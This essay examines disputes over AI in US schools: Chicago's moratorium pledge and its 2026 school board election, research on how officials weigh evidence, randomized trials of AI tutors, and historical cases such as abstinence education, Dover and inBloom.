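The groups organizing against AI in schools today consist mostly of parents and grew out of disputes over screens and student data. Parents in Los Angeles started Schools Beyond Screens, which now has a Chicago branch. That branch sponsored a pledge for school board candidates with Illinois Families for Public Schools, a parent group that has lobbied for stronger privacy protection. In New York, the AI Moratorium Coalition asked for a two-year halt. The city settled on one year, through eighth grade, according to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *NY & LA limit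 screentime, genAI in schools*. The halt affects nearly 600,000 students (Gioino 2026).

Like the Gablers, these groups supply wording that other people can reuse, but they don't need to review products one by one. The Chicago pledge covers all generative AI. Illinois Families for Public Schools' *CPS Board Candidates*, a scorecard of who had signed, lists four commitments:

- a three-year moratorium on generative AI in Chicago Public Schools
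- a chief privacy officer reporting to the district's chief executive
- limits on screen time in every grade, with no child assigned a device before third grade
- no collection of face scans, fingerprints or voiceprints, with an exception for some students with disabilities

A ban on the whole category spares parents the problem of testing chatbots whose answers change. It also removes useful products along with poor ones. (The organizers' own scorecard runs on Lovable, a service that uses AI to build websites, though the pledge applies only to schools.)

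The case for the pledge rests partly on a 2026 Brookings report. Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that the current risks of generative AI in children's education "overshadow its benefits." Cassie Creswell, head of Illinois Families for Public Schools, argues that the district has expanded its use of technology without enough evidence that the technology helps children learn.

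Creswell counted it as an early success when the district shelved a plan to give high school students Gemini. District officials told Chalkbeat that they had put the plan on hold in May because of feedback from teachers (*Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools*, 2026). The pledge campaign began in July, so it can't have caused the decision, though the group's earlier lobbying may have contributed.

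Critics of the pledge agree with a good deal of this. Janice Jackson, a former chief executive of the Chicago schools now at the Aspen Institute, a think tank, called much educational technology "junk" and worries about what companies do with student data. But she opposes an outright ban, arguing that students who never learn to use AI well at school will fall behind those in richer districts. Supporters answer that children can get a full education with little technology. The two sides disagree mainly about whether schools can teach careful use now with existing products or should wait for better evidence.

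Teachers' unions are less united than the parents. The Massachusetts Teachers Association wants to keep AI out of schools for now, but in 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a national union, announced a $23 million training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such deals give a union's caucuses, the factions that compete in its internal elections, a chance to campaign for a stricter position than the leadership's.

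The cause also crosses party lines. *The fight over screens in schools has no political home* (Altavena, 2026) reports that candidates in the 2026 midterms who disagreed about most other things backed limits on screens and AI in schools, and that neither party had claimed the issue. Sex education never had this kind of support from both parties. Such a coalition can find allies on almost any board, but those allies may want different things. An opt-out could satisfy a conservative who wants parents to decide, but it would do nothing for a union member worried about teachers' jobs.

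### Who is rarely heard

Families whose children rely on assistive technology have a lot at stake in an AI moratorium. Students with dyslexia or limited use of their hands may need software that reads aloud, takes dictation or predicts the next word, and some of these tools now use generative AI. IEPs and 504 plans set out support for children with disabilities, and the Chicago pledge allows an exception where a student's plan requires biometric data. The scorecard lists that exception only under biometrics and lists none for the AI moratorium.

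The pledge's sponsors have also singled out Amira, an AI reading tutor that records children's voices. The district says Amira has shown promising results with struggling readers when teachers use it alongside ordinary lessons. Chalkbeat's article on the pledge quotes advocates, candidates, Jackson and the district, but no parent whose child uses Amira. These parents usually deal with the school in private meetings about their own child. To defend Amira at a board meeting, they would have to describe their child's reading difficulties in front of strangers, and they may not know that anyone has proposed removing it.

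Parents who want something milder than a ban are also easy to miss, because pledges and petitions rarely include a middle option. At a Chicago committee meeting in December 2026, Jennifer Toure told members that her young children had mentioned watching television or doing a Khan Academy lesson in class. She asked for clear policies and for the schools to tell families about screen time, Kelleher reported. She did not ask for a moratorium. The superintendent said the district would work with its unions on how to inform parents.

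Students use these products more than anyone else, and most of them are too young to vote. Chicago had a group of high school students spend the summer of 2026 designing a student council on AI and drafting a handbook. This gives some students a say, but the district sets the terms. Parents who aren't citizens can't vote for the board either. One board member, Emma Lozano, has proposed a resolution supporting their right to vote.

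### Chicago's 2026 school board election

For about 30 years Chicago's mayor appointed the school board. In 2024 voters chose ten members for the first time and the mayor chose eleven, and on November 3, 2026, all 21 seats were on the ballot. Illinois Families for Public Schools used the election to seek commitments from candidates before they took office, and 23 of the 45 had signed its pledge by September 1. The scorecard later listed 24 signers, one refusal and 21 who had not responded.

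The scorecard's categories are cruder than they look, since they put Debby Pope and Ellen Rosenfeld on opposite sides despite their similar views. Pope signed the pledge but worried that an outright ban would make it harder to teach students about a technology they already use. Rosenfeld did not sign, though she shared many of the pledge's concerns. She was uncomfortable with a commitment lasting years and unsure that the board had the authority to impose it.

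About half of Chicago's registered voters took part in the midterm, and more than 85 percent of them voted in the school board races (Amin, 2026, *More than 85% of Chicago’s midterm voters weighed in*). That is a little over 40 percent of registered voters, even though a coding error left some polling places short of ballots (Schwaller, 2026, *Chicago election board blames coding error for ballot shortages amid high turnout*). The 2024 school board election drew over half of voters, helped by the presidential race (Chalkbeat, 2024, *‘Pretty impressive’*). Holding the vote in November of an even year clearly raises turnout, and the Fordham Institute recommends that other districts consider it. But many of those people came to vote in other races, so the larger group voting for school board has probably thought less about the schools. Three Chicago candidates still ran unopposed, and two faced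 only write-in opponents.

The Chicago school board campaign was mostly about money and the Chicago Teachers Union. Spending passed $10 million, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board election results are coming in* (2026). The union hoped to keep its majority on the board, which wealthy donors and groups that favor school choice wanted to end. Jessica Biggs, a board member and former principal, won the presidency with nearly half the vote. She had the backing of the school support staff's union and more than $1 million from the billionaire Michael Sacks, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026). She defeated Hilario Dominguez, a teachers' union organizer, and Victor Henderson, a lawyer who paid for his own campaign.

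Biggs and Dominguez had both signed the pledge. Henderson, who had not, received about 17 percent of the vote. More than four in five voters chose a signer, so anyone who cared only about AI had no way to choose between the two leading candidates. The profile of Biggs in WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago’s First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026) describes her plans for the budget and early reading and arithmetic but does not mention AI.

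The district races offer a better test of whether signers did well. *Chicago School Board Election Results* (Kelleher, 2026) listed the winners and leaders early on November 4. Among the races for the presidency and the eleven districts from 1A to 6A, ten had at least one signer running against at least one non-signer. Signers won five of those and narrowly led two more, while non-signers won two and led one. If all the leads held, signers took seven of the ten. Picking each winner at random from the candidates on the scorecard would have given signers about five, and with so few races, the difference could easily be luck.

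Many signers also had the advantage of already being known to voters. In late August, Illinois Families for Public Schools' *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting* counted 12 of the 21 sitting members among them. But Ed Bannon and Aaron "Jitu" Brown, the two signers in these races who clearly lost to candidates who had not signed, were incumbents. Their opponents outspent them by about six to one and nine to one. Margie Luczak, the retired police officer who beat Bannon, named run-down sports fields and property taxes as her district's main concerns. Claudia Peralta, another signer, won despite being heavily outspent. None of this suggests that the pledge decided a race, but no one seems to have lost a seat because of it.

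A majority of the sitting board had signed the pledge by August, and Creswell had asked that board to act in the fall, but there was still no moratorium by early December. That month, a question from Karen Zaccor, a board member who had signed the pledge and won her race in November, drew the promise of a filter for Google's AI summaries. Officials said at the same meeting that they were working on a policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts, and would bring it to the board. The new members take office in January 2027. Most board business needs only a simple majority of eleven votes, and the commitments on the scorecard set no date for a vote.

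## What evidence changes a board's mind

Before a board votes on a proposal like Chicago's moratorium, its members have usually heard several kinds of evidence. Staff present research, or a vendor's summary of it, along with local data such as test scores or, in Haverford, the number of teachers who already had one of the products. Parents and teachers testify about what they have seen. Opponents read out excerpts from the material, which can mislead, as the Kanawha County fliers did when they reproduced books the district had never adopted. The district's lawyer advises on what a court might do, often in closed session.

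Any board member can open a book and check whether an excerpt is there. A study takes longer to read, and it usually concerns children in another state or country. Few members have the training to judge its methods, so they depend on whoever summarizes it. Reformers have nevertheless spent decades urging officials to rely on research, and several teams have tested whether officials do.

### How officials use research

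Robert Asen, who teaches communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, led the closest study of school boards, which followed three in Wisconsin. The William T. Grant Foundation's *How School Boards Weigh Research Findings in Policymaking* describes a plan to film every meeting for two years and interview members and residents. No Child Left Behind, the federal education law of the time, ranked research by its methods. The foundation's *The Research Says* reports that the boards used the word "research" much more loosely and mixed research with other evidence. A study's meaning in a meeting depended on who had brought it up and who was listening, and members kept asking how it applied to their own district. Asen later wrote for the foundation that local decisions also depend on expertise, trust, scarcity and ideology. His team could describe how members talked about research but could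 not tell whether it changed votes, because they could not see how the same meeting would have gone without it.

*Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,079 officials in state and district education agencies. Most were district leaders and administrators, the kind of people who write the recommendations that boards vote on.

In the first experiment, each official chose five times between two imaginary studies of charter schools to guide a decision in their own district. Nakajima varied the studies' size, method and setting at random and left out their results, so officials couldn't choose a study for its conclusion. Raising the sample from 500 students to 2,000 made officials 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study, and using ten sites instead of one added 14 points. Officials also preferred studies of places like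 their own, and were 0.3 points less likely to choose a study for every percentage point by which its poverty rate differed from their district's.

A study's method made almost no difference. Some of the imaginary studies compared students who had won a charter school place in a lottery with students who had lost, and others compared charter students with everyone else. Researchers care a great deal about this distinction, because families who seek out a charter school may differ from families who don't, and a lottery evens out those differences. Three-quarters of the officials understood random assignment when Nakajima tested them on it. Officials who scored higher on the whole test of scientific reasoning did favor the lottery studies, but only by 1.3 points for each extra right answer. Researchers at the Center for Global Development similarly found that officials in developing countries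 were no more likely to change their minds when told that a study was a randomized trial. A newer experiment, reported in *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), suggests that the size of the effect, the local context and the feasibility of the program influence officials' recommendations most.

Nakajima's second experiment was about persuasion. Officials predicted how much charter schools raised math scores in a poor urban district, and their average guess was 0.03 standard deviations. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how spread out scores are. A student in the middle who gains 0.25 SD overtakes about 10 percent of the group.) Researchers' estimate from earlier lottery studies was 0.25. Some officials saw that figure alone, some saw it with a short explanation of how a lottery makes the comparison fair, and some saw other officials' guesses. A control group saw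 nothing. Nakajima then calculated how much weight, π, each group gave to the new information:

new belief = (1 − π) × old belief + π × new information

At first, officials gave the researchers' figure a weight of about 0.35, whether or not they had read the explanation, and gave other officials' guesses about 0.25. Six weeks later, officials who had seen only the figure gave it a weight of 0.07, while those who had also read the explanation gave it 0.20. For an official who began with the average guess, a weight of 0.20 means moving from 0.03 to about 0.07, which is still much closer to the original guess than to the researchers' figure.

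The explanation also made no significant difference to what officials recommended. In the follow-up survey, they ranked several policy issues for their own agency, and those who had read the explanation ranked charter schools about as high as the others did. This is a weak test, though, because an official can believe that charter schools work and still think something else is more urgent.

Cities often don't adopt a change they have tested on their own residents, even though the evidence should be relevant to them. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied 30 US cities that had run 73 randomized trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to things like letters to residents. The cities adopted the tested change in 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes they adopted. As Jason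 Collins points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, they adopted 30 percent of the changes that had clearly worked and 25 percent of those whose measured effect was in the wrong direction. Cities adopted changes with larger effects more often (38 percent for the top third, 17 percent for the bottom third), but with so few trials the gap could be chance.

In a 2022 working paper, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos found that the best predictor of whether a city kept a change it had tested was whether the change altered a message the city already sent. Cities mostly dropped changes that required a new message, even an electronic one that cost nothing extra to send, so the researchers blame inertia more than money. Experts and practitioners had expected evidence to matter more.

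Research had more effect in Brazil, where Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. According to the Chazen Institute's *The Power of Knowledge*, political leaders were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations and were more likely to change their beliefs when the study was large. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

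A mayor can send reminder letters without a public vote and few residents will object, whereas a school board needs a majority and residents may disagree about whether children should use the product at all. So the Brazilian result is probably close to the largest effect that research can have by itself. The American findings on inertia apply more directly, because AI often arrives inside software that a district already uses. Like a change to an existing letter, an added AI feature is easy to keep and stays in use until somebody makes the effort to remove it.

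### Sex education as a long test

Disputes over sex education have lasted long enough to show what happens when good trials come out partway through. In 1996 Congress approved $50 million a year for abstinence education. States had to add three dollars for every four federal dollars, and courses had to teach that sex outside marriage was likely to be harmful. Congress also ordered an evaluation.

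In April 2007, Christopher Trenholm and colleagues at Mathematica, a research company, published a study of 2,057 young people who had applied to four abstinence programs in Virginia, Florida, Wisconsin and Mississippi. A random draw decided who got a place. Between three and a half and six and a half years later, about half of those who got a place had had sex, as had about half of those who did not. In both groups, those who had had sex had started at the same average age, 14.9, and reported similar numbers of partners. The two groups also had unprotected sex at similar rates, so the survey did not support opponents' warning that abstinence teaching would put teenagers off condoms.

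Many states turned down the money. The Washington Post counted at least 14 by December 2007, and about half had dropped out by 2009. The report may have influenced some of these decisions, but several came before it. California had never accepted the grants, and Maine and New Jersey had already withdrawn. Ohio's new Democratic governor, Ted Strickland, announced his decision in March 2007, a few weeks before publication. Stricter federal rules issued in 2006 had also made the grants less attractive. Virginia is better evidence that research influenced policy. Governor Tim Kaine ended the state's participation in November 2007, and his office pointed to the lack of results.

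The refusals did not last. Congress let the program lapse in 2009 and revived it in 2010, at the same $50 million a year, as part of the health care law. Roughly thirty states applied, although nobody had overturned the evaluation. The same law created a separate fund for courses that also taught contraception.

Supporters of abstinence education had a new trial to cite by then, though it had not tested the curriculum they used it to defend. In February 2010 John Jemmott and colleagues reported on an eight-hour abstinence course for Black sixth and seventh graders in a northeastern city. Two years later about a third of them had started having sex, compared with nearly half of a control group. But the course advised children to wait until they were ready, not until marriage, and it did not disparage condoms, so it would not have qualified for the federal grants.

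The best evidence on the other side came much later. In 2022 Nicholas Mark and Lawrence Wu published a study of 55 counties where organizations had received federal money for more comprehensive sex education. They compared the change in teen birth rates after the funding began with the trend in counties that received none, and estimated that the money had reduced teen births by a little over 3 percent on average. They used records of every birth in a county, so their results did not depend on teenagers' survey answers. But the grants were not assigned at random, and the effect is small next to the national decline in teen births of about 40 percent between 2010 and 2016. The study also came too late for the biggest fight over that money. In 2017 the Trump administration told 81 grantees that their funding would end two years early, and they kept it only by going to court.

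Parents' views were fairly steady throughout. In a 2004 survey by NPR, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School, 7 percent of Americans opposed any sex education in schools and 15 percent wanted abstinence taught without information on contraception. In California, Norman Constantine and colleagues found in 2007 that 89 percent of parents preferred comprehensive courses. Those parents mostly gave practical reasons, such as the consequences of not knowing about contraception, while parents who preferred abstinence-only courses mostly talked about morality. A trial can change the mind of a parent with practical concerns, but it is much less likely to persuade one who thinks the lesson itself is wrong.

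Local policy did not closely follow what parents said they wanted. In a national survey of superintendents published in 1999, about a third of the districts with a sex education policy required abstinence-only teaching. Superintendents named state directives as the biggest influence on the policy far more often than they named the school board.

So the trials seem to have given officials who were already leaning one way a reason to act, and perhaps moved a few in the middle. They also led supporters of abstinence courses to call their approach "sexual risk avoidance" and to look for trials of their own. The research had some influence, but it did not settle the question for school boards in 2007 and has not settled it since.

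### The cost of losing in court

Legal advice can have more force than research because a court can order the board to pay. In October 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 to tell ninth-grade biology students about "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and about intelligent design, the idea that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. The science teachers objected and later refused to read the required statement, so administrators read it. Before the vote, the district's lawyer had warned that talk of returning religion to the schools would strengthen a lawsuit. The majority went ahead after the Thomas More Law Center, a conservative Christian law firm, promised free representation.

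Eleven parents sued. After a six-week trial, Judge John E. Jones III ruled in December 2005 that intelligent design was not science and that the policy violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. The district's own lawyers had worked for free, but federal civil rights law lets a court make the losing side pay the winners' legal fees, which came to more than $2 million. The parents' lawyers settled for $1,000,011, or about $270 for each of the district's roughly 3,700 students.

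Six weeks before the ruling, Dover's voters had removed the eight board members who were up for election, and the new board did not appeal. Changes elsewhere are easier to credit to the court. The ruling bound only Dover, but in January 2006 a California district settled a suit by ending a course on intelligent design, and in February Ohio's state board of education voted 11–4 to drop a lesson plan that encouraged students to criticize evolution. Scientists had been objecting to the Ohio plan for years, but by February a similar policy had also lost in court, at a known price.

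Dover also shows the limits of legal advice, since a warning from the district's lawyer did not stop a majority that was sure of its cause and thought someone else would pay. A warning also carries weight only if the law is reasonably clear. The rule against teaching religious doctrine as science was already well established, but no comparable rule settles whether a board may assign a chatbot. The main student privacy law gives parents little leverage, because the Supreme Court decided in 2002 that individuals cannot sue to enforce it. Disability law does allow suits, and a board could be sued either for using a product that a blind student can't use or for a ban that takes away a dyslexic student's reading software.

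### Three trials of AI tutors

Without a clear legal answer, boards considering AI tutors will hear a lot about research. Little of it was useful until 2026, when randomized trials in Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Maryland came out within months of each other. Their results look contradictory.

The most favorable evidence came from Google, which makes the product. Its *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade math classrooms in 12 Sierra Leonean schools. Researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, pupils worked in pairs on shared tablets or computers, and the teacher introduced the lesson, set the questions and led a discussion afterwards. Scores in the Gemini classrooms rose by 0.258 SD more than in the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google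 hired an outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the tests, which removes one source of bias.

The estimated gain of 0.258 SD is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. The AEA RCT Registry records 1,763 enrolled students, of whom 1,423 are in the balanced panel. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation by which a student started ahead. If that relationship is linear, a student who started about 1.3 SD below average would have gained nothing (0.258 ÷ 0.195 ≈ 1.3). Google acknowledges the pattern and says it wants to reverse it.

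The Tennessee trial lasted much longer and took place in ordinary American schools. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) worked with 18 middle schools in Hamilton County over two school years. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in math spent their daily remedial session on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Students who were behind in the other grades had their usual remedial sessions.

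Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and Oreopoulos and Low put the gain at 0.14 SD for students who took part for the whole second year. But students gain about as much from practicing on Khan Academy without the AI. Records of what students typed suggest this may be because they made little use of it. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo at least once, but a typical student wrote to it on only about one practice day in three. Even in sessions where they had made a mistake, that student asked it for help only 17 percent of the time. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the issue is that most students don't use Khanmigo as they would a good tutor.

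Some control classes used other math software without a chatbot, some used worksheets and small-group teaching, and most schools mixed the two. So the trial shows that the whole package did slightly better than what the schools were already doing, but not whether the chatbot contributed anything.

The third trial seemed to find harm. The University of Maryland had built an AI assistant that answered questions from each course's materials. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost asked for a study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, would add it to their classes (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant,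 and recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 SD lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but the evidence for this was weaker. The estimated losses among students who were the first in their family to attend college were more than twice those of other students.

The education professor Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, thinks the main claims do not hold up, mostly because only about 15 percent of the students who had access ever opened the assistant. Some arithmetic supports him. If the whole loss had come through those students, each would have had to lose about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15), a fall from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent. Even the smaller figure implies a loss of about 1.9 SD. So the loss must have come some other way, perhaps from instructors who changed how they taught, or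 it reflects differences among a small number of instructors that were unrelated to AI. Few instructors had set the assistant to guide students toward answers instead of supplying them, and only two had that setting on at the end of the term.

### Why both sides can cite the same trials

Supporters and opponents of an AI tutor can each quote these trials accurately. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wanted to "anchor on" 0.14 SD, the estimate for full participants in the better year, which is about twice the average effect of assignment. EdWorkingPapers' list of press coverage includes a summary that reports "no learning gains" from the same trial. That claim is defensible if it refers only to the chatbot, but it is wrong about the package.

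The Maryland trial is even easier to interpret in opposite ways. Bartanen treats the fact that few students used the assistant as a reason to doubt the result. L O L G O P (2026), a pseudonymous critic of AI in schools, finds the result more alarming for the same reason in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, because grades dropped, according to the headline, for "Even Those Who Didn't Use It". A board member who heard only one of these accounts might not know the other existed.

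Differences in how people used the AI explain part of the disagreement. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, and students scored 0.32 SD higher on exams they mostly took in person, on paper. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews other trials, including one by Gan and colleagues with 95 undergraduates. A structured way of prompting a chatbot raised scores by 0.86 SD, while a chatbot without one had almost no effect. But guidance doesn't always help. When Franco and colleagues gave 572 Nottingham students a short lesson in Esperanto, those with a chatbot did no better than those without one, whether or not they had brief written advice on using it.

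A district that buys a product is also choosing how to use it, but the contract covers only the product. In the Sierra Leone study, teachers had a day of training and ran every AI lesson themselves. If a district cites that study and then gives students a chatbot to use by themselves, its evidence is about a different way of using AI.

The officials in Nakajima's experiment would probably discount the Sierra Leone study anyway, because the country is so unlike their own. They might be too impressed by a fourth study, in Deer Valley, Arizona, because it has the large sample and ordinary American setting they liked. About 6,000 middle schoolers there had access to Goblins, a math practice website with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, translated this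 into three extra months of learning. But nobody assigned students to use Goblins more or less, and keener students may have chosen to practice more. Barshay reports this limitation, which a vendor might leave out.

### What the trials leave unmeasured

Parents who oppose classroom AI often worry about things these trials did not test, such as the harm to critical thinking that most parents in RAND's surveys expected. The trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee measured math scores, and the Maryland trial measured grades and online activity. None could show whether students who rely on a chatbot at 12 write worse essays at 16. The Sierra Leone trial lasted eight weeks and the Maryland trial one semester. Only the Tennessee trial ran for more than a year, and Oreopoulos and Low had planned to use state test results as a second main outcome, but these were not yet ready in August.

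Average scores also don't measure rare harm. A product could raise a district's math results while giving a few children dangerous advice, and the trial would count as a success. Scores also don't show what happens to students' data. Researchers in Sierra Leone analyzed 113,344 messages, after removing names and other identifying details, to see how students used Gemini. Collecting such messages is useful for research, but inBloom's critics objected to this kind of data collection.

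The products also keep changing, so a board that votes in 2027 will be choosing one that nobody has tested in quite that form. Google updated Gemini partway through the Sierra Leone trial, so students used one model for six weeks and a newer one for three. After the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo so that it starts up during practice without waiting for students to ask. That might fix the main problem that Oreopoulos and Low found, but an earlier change gives some reason for doubt. In January 2026 Khan Academy set the chat window to open by default, and students messaged the tutor no more often than before.

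Boards might respond by asking for a local pilot, which both the members in Asen's study and the officials in Nakajima's would want. Most districts are too small for a pilot to measure learning gains reliably. Suppose a district wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.07 SD, about what the Tennessee trial found, using the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. If it assigns students individually and compares their final scores, it needs 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.07)² = 3,200 students in each group, or 6,400 in all. (The 2.8 reflects the 80 percent chance and the 5 percent standard.) Adjusting for earlier scores can cut that by half or more, but assigning whole classes raises it again. The average American district has fewer than 4,000 students in all grades combined. A finding of "no significant difference" from a small pilot is therefore almost uninformative, and a big gain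 is probably luck.

A district can find out much more cheaply whether students use the product. In a Stanford study described by LA School Report, students were supposed to spend two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI tutor. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. A board could get figures like these from the vendor within a term, without a control group. Low use doesn't prove that a tutor is bad, but it means the district is paying for something most students ignore. The National School Boards Association's *What Does the Research Say?* passes on Asen's advice that members ask about credible evidence and gently probe for specifics. Minutes of use per student would be a good first figure to ask for.

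### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this mixed, the outcome depends on who has to make the case. On the Tennessee results, Khanmigo fails if the vendor must show that its AI helps students learn, because the rise in scores can be explained without the chatbot. It passes easily if objectors must show that the AI does harm, because scores went up. A board could approve or reject it on the same evidence without misreading the research.

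Boards seldom decide openly who bears the burden of proof, and the procedure usually settles it. A moratorium puts the burden on supporters, who must give a reason to lift it. A feature that Google turns on by default puts the burden on objectors, who must notice it and then persuade someone to switch it off. The University of Maryland put the burden on the product, since the provost wanted results before the rollout. Some districts avoid the question with a flat rule. An official quoted by LA School Report said that an intervention for struggling students "has to come from a human teacher."

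The federal Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 directs schools toward programs with evidence behind them and ranks randomized trials highest, but its lowest tier accepts a reasoned argument that a program should work, as long as someone is studying the effects. An AI company with a plausible theory of learning could meet that tier without any results. The law review essay *Two Cheers for Evidence* argues that the act's evidence provisions constrain policy choices very little, and that citizens disagree too deeply about the purpose of education for research to settle much.

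The case for putting the burden of proof on vendors is strongest in schools, because children have to attend and vendors have the money and usage records to run trials, which parents lack. Most students lose little by waiting a year, given how small the gains in Tennessee were.

The opposing argument is that schools hold almost nothing else to this standard. Hardly any textbooks have been tested in randomized trials, and neither have most of the remedial sessions that AI tutors would replace. The best human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 SD or more, but it often costs several thousand dollars a student each year, and districts struggle to find tutors. Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 a student. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found that AI tutors produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors. Adults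 studying for an exam are unusually motivated, so this result is weak evidence about sixth graders in a remedial class. But a ban also has a downside for children who would otherwise get no tutor, and nobody has run a trial of a moratorium.

Boards have reason to require more evidence for AI products when the decision to adopt them would be hard to reverse. A board can let a one-year contract for an optional math tutor lapse, but it may not be able to meaningfully reverse a decision to let a company collect recordings of young children's voices, or to move every class onto software it can't leave. A single vote on "AI" makes it difficult to hold these products to different standards.

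The choice also affects whether anyone learns more. The Maryland trial exists because an administrator delayed the rollout for it. Researchers have no comparison group once a feature is on for everybody, and nobody to study if it is banned entirely. A large district could avoid both problems by giving a product first to half of its schools, chosen by lottery. Chalkbeat reported in its newsletter that New York City officials were still deciding whether to allow AI teaching tools when the Tennessee results appeared. The city has enough schools to run a trial like that.

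Even a perfect trial showing that a tool improves learning would not answer some objections. A mother who doesn't want a company to keep her son's conversations with a chatbot is unlikely to change her mind because his math score rose by 0.08 SD. The parents who fought inBloom made similar arguments about who held their children's records and who had agreed to it.

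## How protest stopped earlier school technology

Protest by parents was the main reason that inBloom, a student data platform, closed little more than a year after its launch in February 2013. Protest played a smaller part in other school technology failures. Los Angeles schools dropped their iPad plan because of problems with the purchase, and their chatbot, Ed, because its vendor collapsed. Protest led some districts to drop Summit Learning, an online teaching program, but hundreds of schools kept using it.

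### What inBloom was for

A school district may keep attendance, test scores and special education plans in different companies' software, and some records on paper. A teacher who wants to see all of a student's records has to open several programs, and a company with a new app has to build a separate connection to each system. inBloom offered one online database where states and districts could keep all of these records in a standard format. Apps would need only one connection, and the state or district would decide who could see which records.

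Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan (2017) give the fullest account in *The Legacy of inBloom*, though it is largely an insiders' account. They interviewed 18 people, most of whom had helped build the platform or worked for an agency, district or company involved with it. The only opposition leader among them was Leonie Haimson, who ran the New York parents' group Class Size Matters. The researchers also disclose that their institute, Data & Society, had received money from the Gates Foundation, and that McCormick had worked for a contractor on New York's part of the project.

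The idea for inBloom came from Wireless Generation, which had worked on New York City's earlier student data system. In 2010 Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought 90 percent of the company. The Gates Foundation put $83.3 million into the project the next year. Race to the Top, a federal grant program, gave states a reason to join by offering money for data systems to support instruction, but it also set deadlines. inBloom's chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, said he would normally have started with a small product and expanded, but promises had already been made to the states, so inBloom had to be big and secure from its first day.

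### How nine states became three

By January 2013 the project counted nine states with more than 11 million students: Colorado, Delaware, Georgia, Illinois, Kentucky, Louisiana, Massachusetts, New York and North Carolina. But Delaware, Georgia and Kentucky were only observers and never made concrete plans (Kamisar, 2014, *InBloom Sputters Amid Concerns About Privacy of Student Data*). Several others had only one pilot district each.

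Opposition to inBloom began before its launch. In 2011 a Gates Foundation official wrote a blog post that promised teachers a "huge app store" with the best features of Netflix and Facebook but did not mention privacy. Haimson, alarmed by the comparison with Facebook, published an attack on the project that year, citing the phone hacking scandal at News Corp's British newspapers. By April 2013 she was warning parents that companies would receive their children's names, test scores, and disciplinary and health records. inBloom answered that no outside company could see any data unless a state or district authorized it. This did not reassure Haimson, who thought states and districts should not make that decision without parents' consent.

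Two news stories in 2013 helped her. In June, Edward Snowden revealed how much data the National Security Agency collected on Americans, and later that year hackers stole card details from millions of customers of the retailer Target.

Louisiana left inBloom first, in April 2013, after parents protested over conflicting reports that districts were identifying children by their Social Security numbers. In May, Georgia's school superintendent told a town hall meeting that he would not share student data with inBloom, and reporters learned that Delaware and Kentucky had no plans to share data either. Guilford County, North Carolina's only pilot district, dropped out in August without giving a reason.

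Jefferson County, Colorado, should have been the hardest district for opponents to win. Its staff had made videos explaining the project, which officials elsewhere admired, and teachers, including union officers, had asked the school board to support it. According to the superintendent, Cynthia Stevenson, the opposition began with one mother and spread to a few schools with very active parents. In November 2013 three newly elected members gave the board a majority against the pilot, and the district ended it that month. Stevenson told Kamisar that the critics were not a majority of parents. She was defending her own project, but the election does not prove her wrong. Voters were also angry about a proposed state tax increase, and a small group that votes on one issue can outweigh a larger one that hardly thinks about it.

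Protest was not the only reason for leaving inBloom. Chicago's school district, which had 404,000 students, turned it down because the district could manage its own data, according to its spokeswoman. By the end of November only Illinois, Massachusetts and New York were left, and Massachusetts was undecided.

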